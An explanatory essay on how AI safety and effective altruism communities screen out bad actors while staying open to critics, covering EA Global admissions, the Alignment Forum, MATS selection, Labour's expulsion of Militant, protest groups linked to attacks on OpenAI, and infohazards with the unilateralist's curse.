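# How AI safety communities can screen out bad actors and stay open to criticism

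## The problem and the communities that face it

AI safety communities are loose networks of researchers, funders, students and writers who work to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm. They have reasons to be selective about whom they admit. Some of what they know could be dangerous if misused, their grants total hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and many members live as well as work together, which gives an abusive or dishonest person many opportunities to do harm. A community that admits everybody and shares everything will eventually be exploited. But if it trusts only its own members, it loses the outsiders who would have pointed out its mistakes, and it may not notice the loss because the remaining members agree with one another.

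That second danger often arises simply because it is convenient to work with people one already knows. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the independent researcher Alex Altair describes choosing members for a new team. He finds it easy to take on someone familiar, but with a stranger, "now I have to vet you." Choosing friends saves the work of vetting, but it also tends to select people who already share the group's views. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why AI safety researchers outside universities did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One of their reasons was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

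### Where the communities came from

Many of the field's early people and much of its money came from two overlapping movements. One is the rationalist community, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and Transformer traces modern alignment research, the attempt to make AI act according to human values, to that work. Many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field.

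The other is effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early members cared mostly about causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and the danger from AI became a higher priority later. The movement is fairly uniform. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, the average age was 32, and about 69% of respondents were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left. This uniformity made EA an easy target when Trump administration officials began attacking it by name in 2026.

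Universities mostly stayed out of AI safety at first, with exceptions such as the centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Krueger recalls that most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." So the people who took the risk seriously built their own nonprofits, training programmes and forums, and many others went to work at AI companies. These places have close ties. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from the companies that build them, and it has hired from EA-linked funders and from 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation.

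A participant in the forum discussion *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* remarked that AI safety "grew up inside EA", whereas global health and animal welfare existed before the movement and do not depend on it. This difference matters to anyone who has to exclude people, because a global health worker who falls out with EA has a very large field to go to, while for a long time an AI safety researcher in the same position had few other places to go.

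More groups now work on AI safety. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do safety work, computer science departments have become more receptive to the subject, and AI companies have their own safety staff, some of whom have no connection with either movement. Researchers in natural language processing study many of the same questions in ordinary academia, and some of them complain that newcomers from the safety world ignore their venues and rediscover their methods. It is hard to say who belongs to either movement, because people join and leave, and some deny ever having been members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now keeps a distance from EA, though eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that many regard him as a key figure in its early days.

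### Who pays and who convenes

AI safety funding comes from many donors. By far the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

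The next largest funders give far less. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list from a smaller funder, estimates 2026 giving at $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $64 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of these figures are best guesses. The funders also overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has long spent the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, but in 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second donor and is paying for $29 million of the roughly $63 million in its main round.

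*Announcing Trace* introduces a database, based partly on estimates, that records $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026 alone equal more than a third of that sum. Few people decide where such money goes. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Someone seeking funding who makes a bad impression on two or three grantmakers may have trouble finding another to approach.

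Much more money may come from the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Anthropic has since listed, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI. If so, much of the scrutiny of AI companies depends on money from people whose wealth rises and falls with those companies.

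EA is broader than its AI wing. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), told eNCA that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. Reid (2026) partly supports this in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reporting that Coefficient and its partner foundation have promised $4.5 billion over three years to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. For 2026 alone, though, the GiveWell commitment is $1 billion, about the same as Coefficient's AI spending.

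The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does most of the work of bringing people together on the EA side. It runs the EA Global conferences. It also funds and advises hundreds of local groups and moderates the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, according to CEA's *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA*. The London conference in June 2025 drew 1,596 people, the most at any EA Global up to then (*A reflection on EA Global London 2025*, 2025). CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025. That number had fallen over the previous two years, following the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been the public face of EA.

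### Nobody is in charge

CEA is not EA's head office, though its conferences, forum and grants to groups can make it look like one. EA has no leader or official spokesperson, and *Two things that I think could make the community better* quotes Max Dalton, CEA's director in 2022, denying that the organisation saw itself as "having or wanting control over the EA community."

The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) receives complaints about members but has modest powers. According to *Our team’s work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022), the team can talk to the person complained about, bar them from CEA's events, tell other groups or organisations about the problem and, very rarely, warn the public. It "doesn't dictate" what local group organisers do. Even for CEA's EA Global conferences, the team gives input on admissions but is not responsible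 for them (CEA, *What does “community health” mean?*). So someone CEA has barred from its conferences can still join a local group that will have them, apply to a funder, post on LessWrong or take a job at an AI company.

The team also has influence beyond its formal powers. In several of the 19 cases that Wise summarises from a year around 2021, it advised a funder about a grant or passed on what it had learned about somebody's conduct. When so few people control the money, a private comment to one of them could well affect a career more than a conference ban would. *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* places the movement somewhere between centralised and decentralised, and calls this "the worst of both worlds" because people assume that someone at the centre is dealing with a problem, and so nobody does. Wise similarly warns members not to assume that anyone has thoroughly screened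 the people they meet at EA groups and events.

### Some terms

A *bad actor* is someone whose conduct harms members or the mission, such as an abuser, a fraudster or a deliberate leaker. Holding unwelcome views does not make someone a bad actor.

A group may want to guard against infohazards, entryism and bad faith. An *infohazard* is true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as a reliable way of getting a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. *Entryism* means joining an organisation in a coordinated way to turn it to another group's ends. For example, thirty activists might join a student AI safety society a week before its elections and vote in their own committee. Someone argues in *bad faith* when they profess one aim in a discussion but conceal another, for example by asking a researcher friendly questions about safety in order to get an embarrassing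 quotation.

Other terms describe what can go wrong among people who trust one another. *Insularity* means getting most of one's colleagues, friends, money and checks on one's ideas from inside one group, as a researcher does when their housemates, employer and reviewers all belong to the same circle. *Deference* means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without assessing the reasons oneself, as when a student puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% because a famous researcher does. The most extreme case is a *high-control group*, which restricts its members' information, relationships, conduct and ability to leave. An example is a house whose leader reads the residents' messages and forbids them to see their families. The term is more exact than "cult", which critics have applied to EA as a whole and journalists to the Zizians, a small group on the rationalist fringe that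 the authorities have linked to several killings.

A *red team* is a group of people assigned to find the faults in a plan, belief or system before opponents find them or events expose them. For example, a funder might pay three outsiders to argue against its biggest grant before signing it.

### Two errors and four restrictions

*Screening* is any procedure for deciding who gets membership, a job, a place at an event, money or information. It can fail through a *wrongful exclusion*, which keeps out or penalises someone harmless (a false positive), or a *missed case*, which lets a bad actor through (a false negative).

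Suppose 1,000 people apply to a conference and ten of them are bad actors. The organisers' screening catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. They turn away about 58 people, about 50 of them harmless, and still admit two bad actors. The numbers are invented, but where bad actors are rare, even a fairly accurate procedure can refuse more innocent people than guilty ones. Stricter screening of the same kind would catch the last two only by refusing even more innocent people. Wise puts this trade-off first in a list of several and is unsure that the team has the balance right. The list also includes taking the shortage of talent seriously while not letting people get away with bad behaviour because their work is valuable.

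How much each error costs depends on what the group is restricting.

| What the group restricts | Example | If it wrongly excludes someone | If it misses a bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A place at a conference or on a training course | A harmless person loses contacts and perhaps a career | Members meet someone who may hurt them |
| Information | An unpublished way round a model's safeguards | A researcher who could have fixed the flaw never sees it | The method spreads and nobody can call it back |
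| Money | A research grant | A sound project may close for lack of another funder | The grant pays for fraud or harmful work |
| Speech | Permission to post on a forum | The group misses a criticism that was correct | A dishonest poster misleads readers until moderators step in |

A rule that suits one row can be wrong for another. A leak is permanent, so it makes sense to withhold a dangerous method from anyone who does not need it, even if nobody suspects them of anything. On a forum run on the same principle, only people the moderators already trusted could post. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, leans that way. According to Transformer, new members must first win the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. The EA Forum is less strict and does not accept or reject posts based on which cause they favour.

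The restrictions also overlap, and what researchers say publicly can affect their funding. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of the researcher's public statements. Information controls meant to hold back dangerous findings can also hold back embarrassing ones. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from the company's reviewers outside the research team were about how a paper would look, rather than whether it was right.

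Wise writes that when the Community Health team hears worrying reports it doesn't have permission to raise with the accused, it may keep that person out of conferences and advise against hiring them as a community organiser. But it usually doesn't object to their working in research or writing, where they have less contact with other people.

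## Deciding whom to admit

In the invented example of a conference with 1,000 applicants, the screen flagged eight of the ten bad actors and about 50 (5%) of the 990 harmless people. Only about 14% of the people flagged were bad actors, so someone who fails such a screen is still probably harmless.

The errors may also fall unevenly. Suppose 99 of the 990 harmless applicants are outspoken critics of the organisers. Reviewers find critics less likeable and flag one in five of them, compared with one in 30 of the other 891. About 20 critics and 30 others are therefore wrongly excluded. Critics make up 10% of the harmless applicants but 40% of the wrongful exclusions. An organiser who looked only at the overall error rate, which is still 5%, would miss this disparity.

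The result changes if the threat is rarer, if the organisers get stricter, or if they check a second time before rejecting anyone.

| | Bad actors flagged | Harmless people flagged | Bad actors as a share of those flagged | Harmless critics flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8 of 10 | 50 | 14% | 20 of 99 |
| Rarer threat: one bad actor in 1,000 | 0.8 of 1, on average | 50 | 1.6% | 20 of 100 |
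| Stricter screen: catches 95%, wrongly flags 15% | 9.5 of 10, on average | 149 | 6% | 59 of 99 |
| Second check on everyone flagged, right 90% of the time | 7.2 of 10, on average | 5 | 59% | 2 of 99 |

The stricter screen catches one or two more bad actors, but it turns away about 100 more harmless people, including most of the critics. A second check helps far more if its mistakes have different causes from the first check's. But if the second reviewer also dislikes critics and confirms every flag against them, all 20 stay out while nearly all the other harmless people get in, and critics make up almost nine in ten of the people wrongly excluded.

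Real organisers can't fill in such a table, because they rarely find out how the people they rejected would have behaved. They can at least count the known critics they turned away and ask someone outside their circle to review those cases.

### EA Global

CEA has published more about its admissions than most organisations in the field. In *EA Global admissions bar*, its events team says one person reviews each application and one or two others look at borderline cases. Reviewers sometimes search for applicants online or contact their references. They mainly assess whether an applicant understands EA's core ideas and is in a position to act on them. Long professional experience can make up for knowing little about EA, but someone who mostly wants to meet like-minded people may not get in.

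The admissions process is mainly a test of fit. Only one of the team's four reasons for having it is to keep out people who have caused trouble at past events or might do so at future ones. The others are to reach the right audience, make the networking useful and spend money well, since each attendee cost about $1,600 in 2024. A short form about someone's career plans would not reveal an abuser. CEA can bar people after complaints, but an abuser whose victims have never complained looks like any other applicant.

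The team welcomes applicants who disagree with the consensus in EA as long as they explain their reasoning. For example, an applicant might acknowledge that few people in EA support their cause and argue that this is a mistake. However, reviewers may also consider whether applicants are open to changing their minds or "strongly attached to particular ideas." A critic who has argued for the same position for years could easily seem too attached to it, especially to a reviewer who thinks the position is wrong.

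CEA turned down about 16% of 3,460 applications in 2024, down from 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2019. Newcomers are rejected more often, and only about half of the undergraduates applying for the first time got into the 2025 Bay Area conference.

In 2022 the rejections led to a public dispute. Li (2022), in *Case Study of EA Global Rejection + Criticisms/Solutions*, describes three rejections in under a year. Li, a physician, discovered EA in 2010, ran a campaign that has led Rutgers University to spend more than $2 million on cage-free eggs, and went into medicine because EA then encouraged people to earn money and give it away. The third application took two hours and came with a personal recommendation from a well-connected friend. CEA rejected it and declined to give feedback. Li then listed possible reasons, including that EA no longer cared about animals and that CEA had marked Li as a troublemaker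 over an unhappy Facebook comment that others had circulated. Li admitted having no evidence for any of these guesses. But without an explanation, an applicant who has criticised the organisers can't tell an ordinary rejection from retaliation.

A recommendation from a respected member is only as reliable as the community's judgement of that member. In that application, Li mentioned that Sam Bankman-Fried had done the statistics for the egg campaign, expecting the connection to help. Two months later, Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed.

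In *Open EA Global* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander quoted Li's comment, then anonymous, and argued that anyone who wants to attend EA Global should be able to. He doesn't trust anybody to identify promising people reliably. In his early twenties he was teaching English for a Japanese company that soon went bankrupt, and he thinks he would have been among the least promising members of the student group that later asked him for advice. He also argued that organisers who select for their current idea of promise will miss new ideas. The conversation he remembered best from the 2017 conference was with a recovering alcoholic who wanted to reduce social pressure to drink.

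Alexander also made a rough estimate with invented numbers. If CEA rejects 1,000 people a year, and 5% of them leave EA because of the rejection while another 5% leave but would have stayed if they had attended a good conference, EA loses 100 people a year.

CEA's lead organiser for EA Global replied that attendees get the most from one-to-one conversations, many of them unplanned, and that experienced people might stop coming if they kept meeting beginners. The organiser described the discouraging effect of rejection as "real but relatively small". After the 2022 San Francisco conference, 53% of attendees wanted the event to stay the same size and 34% wanted it to grow. The organiser conceded that CEA had asked only people who got in. Alexander still didn't see the harm in admitting more people. He pointed out that an expert on plant-based meat at EA Global is already surrounded by economists,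 journalists and AI researchers, and has to plan conversations carefully anyway. His objection is a good one, and the organiser had no figures from CEA's more open events to counter it.

The organiser briefly mentioned screening out troublemakers, but wasn't particularly worried that extra attendees would disrupt talks. CEA could keep a list of people it has barred and admit everyone else, so safety alone does not justify selecting applicants for promise.

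Screening also deters some people from applying. Alexander had stopped applying because he didn't want to take a place from a keen student, and when he mentioned this in a group of five, two others had stopped for similar reasons. The organiser assured him that everyone above the bar gets in, so nobody takes anyone else's place. Another commenter then quoted CEA's acceptance email, in which CEA asked people who couldn't come to let it know "so that we can give your spot to another applicant." CEA changed the wording. Applications still fell from 5,988 in 2022 to 3,460 in 2024. The events team attributes the fall partly to people overestimating the bar and partly to other causes, such as less money for travel. A commenter on CEA's post about how it handles applications contrasted the visible harm from a bad attendee with the "invisible cost" of rejected people who turn against EA. Organisers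 are likely to give too much weight to the harm from bad attendees because they hear about it.

### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum is far more selective than EA Global, but people who don't get in lose less. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum's 2021 FAQ, put the membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong, where everything on the Alignment Forum also appears. The administrators look for a long record of good alignment work that existing members admire. This favours people who already write where those members read, and it can lead the administrators to overlook an excellent researcher who publishes only at academic conferences.

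One such researcher complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. The academic had applied three times and could get an answer only by asking a personal contact to inquire. The forum listed them as a co-author of a review it had published, but they couldn't reply to readers' comments there. Getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting into the forum. They feared that membership based so heavily on trust would make the forum look like "an old boys' club."

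A moderator apologised and explained that a software bug had prevented replies. The moderator added that the application form only collects information for occasional rounds of invitations. Members are more like curators than authors, since they decide what others see. When the team founded the forum, nearly all the researchers it consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open one. Outsiders can comment on LessWrong immediately and hope that a member promotes the comment.

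That is a reasonable defence of limiting who can promote posts. It is less convincing on what outsiders can do when a good comment goes unnoticed, and the academic described the process as "waiting-and-hoping". Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts directly for review, so they at least get a decision.

### Training programmes

Many people enter AI safety through MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. A language model removed the weakest applications and scored the rest, and then mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asks for written answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and two references. Applicants for experimental research who get past the first stage also take one or two assessments of research judgement and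 technical skill.

MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts that reads like an internal paper, found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in, but in three consecutive cohorts it had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. This may understate the test's value, because people who did badly on it rarely got in and so were rarely rated. Even so, the paper recommends giving the test less weight.

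Applicants also gave their opinions by ranking various risks from AI, and MATS scored how closely each ranking matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors chose to rank 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% of those in the highest. The paper calls the risk-ranking question "a cheap and effective screen" and recommends keeping it.

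The ranking score is good at predicting whom MATS and its mentors will choose, but that doesn't show that it identifies better researchers. A low score may mean that an applicant knows little about the field, or that they know it well and disagree with the reference ranking. Asking applicants to explain their ranking would help distinguish the two. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that mentors rate fellows partly on "mission alignment", so later performance ratings wouldn't fully settle whether the score identifies better researchers.

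References also favour insiders. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. People with such referees may be better prepared. In the previous cohort, fellows who had them received slightly higher ratings (7.65 out of 10, against 7.31). But in MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, knowing about the referee did not improve a prediction based on reviewers' scores alone. That comparison covered only 59 fellows, so it is weak evidence. MATS tells applicants that it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, but its data suggest that people already known in the field have an advantage.

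These stages test ability, motivation and agreement about risks. Apart from a conversation with a referee, they are unlikely to reveal whether someone is dishonest or mistreats colleagues.

### Hiring through acquaintances

Employers rely on acquaintances even more openly. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that the strongest hiring signal, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications, was having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

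The interviewees have practical reasons for hiring this way. Few senior researchers have time to supervise anyone, so a bad hire wastes supervision that is already scarce. Someone who has worked beside a candidate for six months has also seen things that no form would show, including how the candidate behaves when an experiment fails or a colleague gets the credit.

Relying on personal recommendations misses good candidates whom nobody in the community knows, and it may also let in bad actors who have friends there. A colleague who likes a candidate may not have heard from the people the candidate treated badly, or may not have believed them. A second endorsement from the same office adds little, because colleagues may share the same prejudices. Employers could ask for a reference from someone the candidate supervised. Some of the people MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which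 would let an organisation try out four or five times as many people as a long fellowship allows, including people nobody there has met. Others find that even three months is too short to tell who can work independently.

### Militant and the Labour Party

Judging applicants one at a time doesn't work well against entryism, because each person who joins may look like an ideal recruit. The best-known British example is Militant, a Trotskyist group that spent more than two decades inside the Labour Party.

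Officially, *Militant* was just a newspaper, founded in 1964, with supporters in the Labour Party. A disciplined organisation called the Revolutionary Socialist League ran it, with its own leaders, paid staff, subscriptions and conferences. The League hid this structure because Labour's constitution barred members of groups that had their own programme and separate propaganda. Its supporters joined inactive local parties, came to every meeting and won votes because few other members turned up. By the early 1970s they controlled Labour's youth wing, which had a seat on the party's national executive.

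Militant's supporters sold its newspaper on street corners, so Labour could easily find out what they believed, but it had to prove that they belonged to a separate organisation. Reg Underhill, the party's national agent, gathered internal Militant documents and reported on them to the executive in 1975. The executive took no action. Many of its members had no sympathy for Militant but remembered earlier purges of the left and didn't want another. After a second inquiry found in 1982 that Militant had broken the rules, Labour expelled the five members of the newspaper's editorial board in 1983, but thousands of supporters remained in the party.

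By then Militant had great influence over Liverpool's new Labour council. The council fought the government over its budget and in 1985 sent redundancy notices to about 31,000 of its workers. Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader, denounced the council at that year's party conference, and the party expelled leading Liverpool members in 1986. It expelled two Militant-supporting MPs, Terry Fields and Dave Nellist, in 1991, sixteen years after Underhill's report.

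The expulsions were slow and damaging. Militant's leaders went to court. In 1986 a judge ruled that members of the executive who had investigated the Liverpool cases could not also decide them. Seven left-wing members then walked out of the hearing, leaving too few people to hold it, and Labour had to create a separate committee for disciplinary cases. The expulsions also divided people who were never in Militant, since many on the left saw them as the start of a purge that would reach them next. But the party did expel Militant's best-known figures, and in 1991 most of the group gave up working inside Labour.

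An AI safety society can guard against the same tactic with two simple rules that don't depend on anyone's opinions. It can require new members to wait a few months before voting, and require committee candidates to declare what other organisations they belong to. If the society still suspects entryism, it should look for evidence of concealed coordination, such as shared instructions or a block of people who joined in the same week, and give the accused a hearing before people who did not investigate them. Any society should be able to tolerate a faction of members who openly agree with one another.

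### The charge of infiltrating Washington

Effective altruists have faced a similar accusation. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving, was paying for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics he quoted said that the fellows, and other groups with the same funder, were drawing policymakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also worried that the resulting rules would favour leading AI companies with ties to the funder.

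Horizon has answered that it is independent, takes no policy positions and gives its funders no say in choosing or placing fellows. The fellows work for their host offices, which decide whether to take them. Outside money for congressional fellows is not unusual. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has run a programme placing scientists in Congress since the 1970s.

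The comparison with Militant fails on the most important point, because Militant hid its organisation from the party it joined, whereas Horizon recruits publicly and its hosts know where the fellows come from. But the reply leaves part of the complaint unanswered, because a fellow who already shares the funder's outlook needs no instructions. If a programme selects people partly for agreeing about which risks matter most, as MATS's scoring of risk rankings might lead it to do, it can shift a policy debate without anyone deceiving anyone. Horizon could answer that worry by publishing its selection criteria and showing that it places fellows who disagree about AI risk.

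### Protest groups and violence

Groups that campaign in public have less control over who takes part, and in 2026 they had to answer for a man who had taken part in theirs. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that at about 4 a.m. on April 10, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive and set a gate alight. Less than an hour later, the authorities allege, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found a document on him about "our impending extinction" from AI.

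Prosecutors charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home with attempted murder, attempted arson and federal offences, and he pleaded not guilty, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The Journal also describes another man, who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he wanted to warn someone, and the police made no arrest.

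Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of two protest groups, one of them PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. He had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

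The other group was Stop AI, which protests at AI companies' offices. By its account, he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone firmly told him it would, and he never posted there again.

Both groups enforced their rules, but neither discovered an attack being prepared. A ban on violent talk clarifies the group's position and may deter people who are wavering, but someone who has already decided to attack can simply stop talking about it. Attackers are also so rare that the calculation for one bad actor in 1,000 is, if anything, too optimistic. A moderator who reported every despairing message about extinction to the police would report almost nobody dangerous, and would drive frightened people away from others who might calm them down. But a direct question about whether violent talk is allowed deserves a private conversation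 as well as an answer.

PauseAI is stricter about who can act in its name. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who leads its separate American branch, as saying that her group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging, and that the suspect never got further than the public server. PauseAI also forbids illegal activity, even if peaceful. But an organiser told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the American branch welcomes anyone who supports its proposals, whether they worry about extinction or something else.

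Elmore says she "kicked out" Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter under these rules because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. The two founded Stop AI in 2024. Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. After that, in November 2025, callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and it has repeated its commitment to nonviolence.

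Elmore had good reason to enforce a rule that her members had accepted. But an excluded person may go on to found a group with nobody in it to restrain them. No one can know whether Kirchner would have behaved differently inside PauseAI, but the case suggests that a group excluding someone over tactics should stay in contact with whoever they join next. If someone has made a threat, the group should also tell the police and the people threatened.

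Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of these groups, thinks screening doesn't address the main problem. She told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force, and thinks that ignoring people's concerns can feed extremism. Both may be right, because even a sincere and correct warning can frighten an unstable person into violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that nonviolent groups give such people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it works.

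### Letting people earn trust role by role

PauseAI uses graded access. Almost anyone can join its public forum, but the group more closely vets anyone who represents it. It decides whether to trust a person separately for each role, according to how much damage someone could do in that role and how the person has behaved so far. EA also has a form of graded access. CEA supports regional EAGx conferences, which are easier to get into than EA Global and suit newcomers better.

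Graded access makes mistakes less harmful. In the opening example, the 50 harmless people miss a whole conference. Under a graded system, they might wait longer to run a workshop, but they could still attend, talk and criticise. Graded access also gives organisers better evidence than a form can, because three months of moderating arguments or handling a small budget shows how someone behaves. Strangers can earn trust this way just as friends of the staff can. Some groups instead test newcomers by demanding sacrifices, but a harmful group can use the same test to bind people to it.

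The system has drawbacks. Somebody has to watch people and make the decisions, and the Alignment Forum's moderators rejected trial memberships partly because they would need a great deal of moderation. Grades can also hurt people's feelings. When Alexander proposed opening EA Global to everyone but restricting its networking app to selected attendees, CEA's organiser replied that this might leave more people feeling like "second-class citizens". A patient bad actor can also rise through the grades. Militant's supporters won their positions by being reliable members for years.

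Even the open lower level needs rules about conduct and someone to enforce them, because an abuser can do harm at a social event without holding any role. At the upper levels, insiders may promote only people who agree with them, so that outsiders can talk but never decide anything. A group can make this less likely by writing down what could go wrong in each role and checking only for that, rather than for agreement on questions such as when dangerous AI will arrive. A treasurer needs financial references and a second person to approve payments, while someone who mentors students needs references from people they have taught or supervised.

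The Alignment Forum dispute shows why it helps to grant permissions separately. People who can promote posts have power over what others read, so it is reasonable to reserve that permission for people with a long record. Replying to comments on one's own paper gives almost no power over anyone, and the academic lost that ability only because the software handled co-authors differently from lead authors.

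## Keeping dangerous information closed and debate open

A group that knows a dangerous method has good reason to tell very few people, because a leak can't be undone. But someone who isn't allowed to see the evidence can't tell whether the group is hiding it because it's dangerous or because it's embarrassing.

### What counts as hazardous

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gives the usual definition of an infohazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it.

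Some hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others lie in a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Bostrom also describes an *attention hazard*, which arises when someone points out an especially potent option among facts that are already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and a published list of what defenders fear most narrows the search. So repeating information that is already online isn't always safe.

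Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is very broad, and his list of types includes embarrassment. A group that withheld everything the term covers could keep its director's expense claims secret because they would be embarrassing. To prevent that, the group has to say in advance which harms justify secrecy.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten researchers each discover the same way of making a pathogen more contagious. All of them want to do good, but each has a 5% chance of mistakenly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 30 researchers, it is about 79%.

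When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the more likely that person is to have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

In their model, nobody is selfish or biased, but each person estimates an action's true value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, there is about an even chance that at least one will.

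Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should do so less often, by enough to cancel the effect. These people could pool their evidence and discuss it, though if the information is hazardous, the discussion may itself disclose it. They could also adjust their judgement by asking what they would believe if everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of the model, someone who knows that one other person could act should go ahead only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54. With three others, the threshold rises to 1.

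Alternatively, they could leave the decision to the group by following existing rules, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. They could still think the group was wrong, and the paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines.

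In the pathogen example, requiring six votes out of ten to publish cuts the chance of wrongly publishing from 40% to less than three in a million. That figure holds only if people make their mistakes independently. If all ten learned what is dangerous from the same senior colleague, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and the vote is little better than that colleague's opinion.

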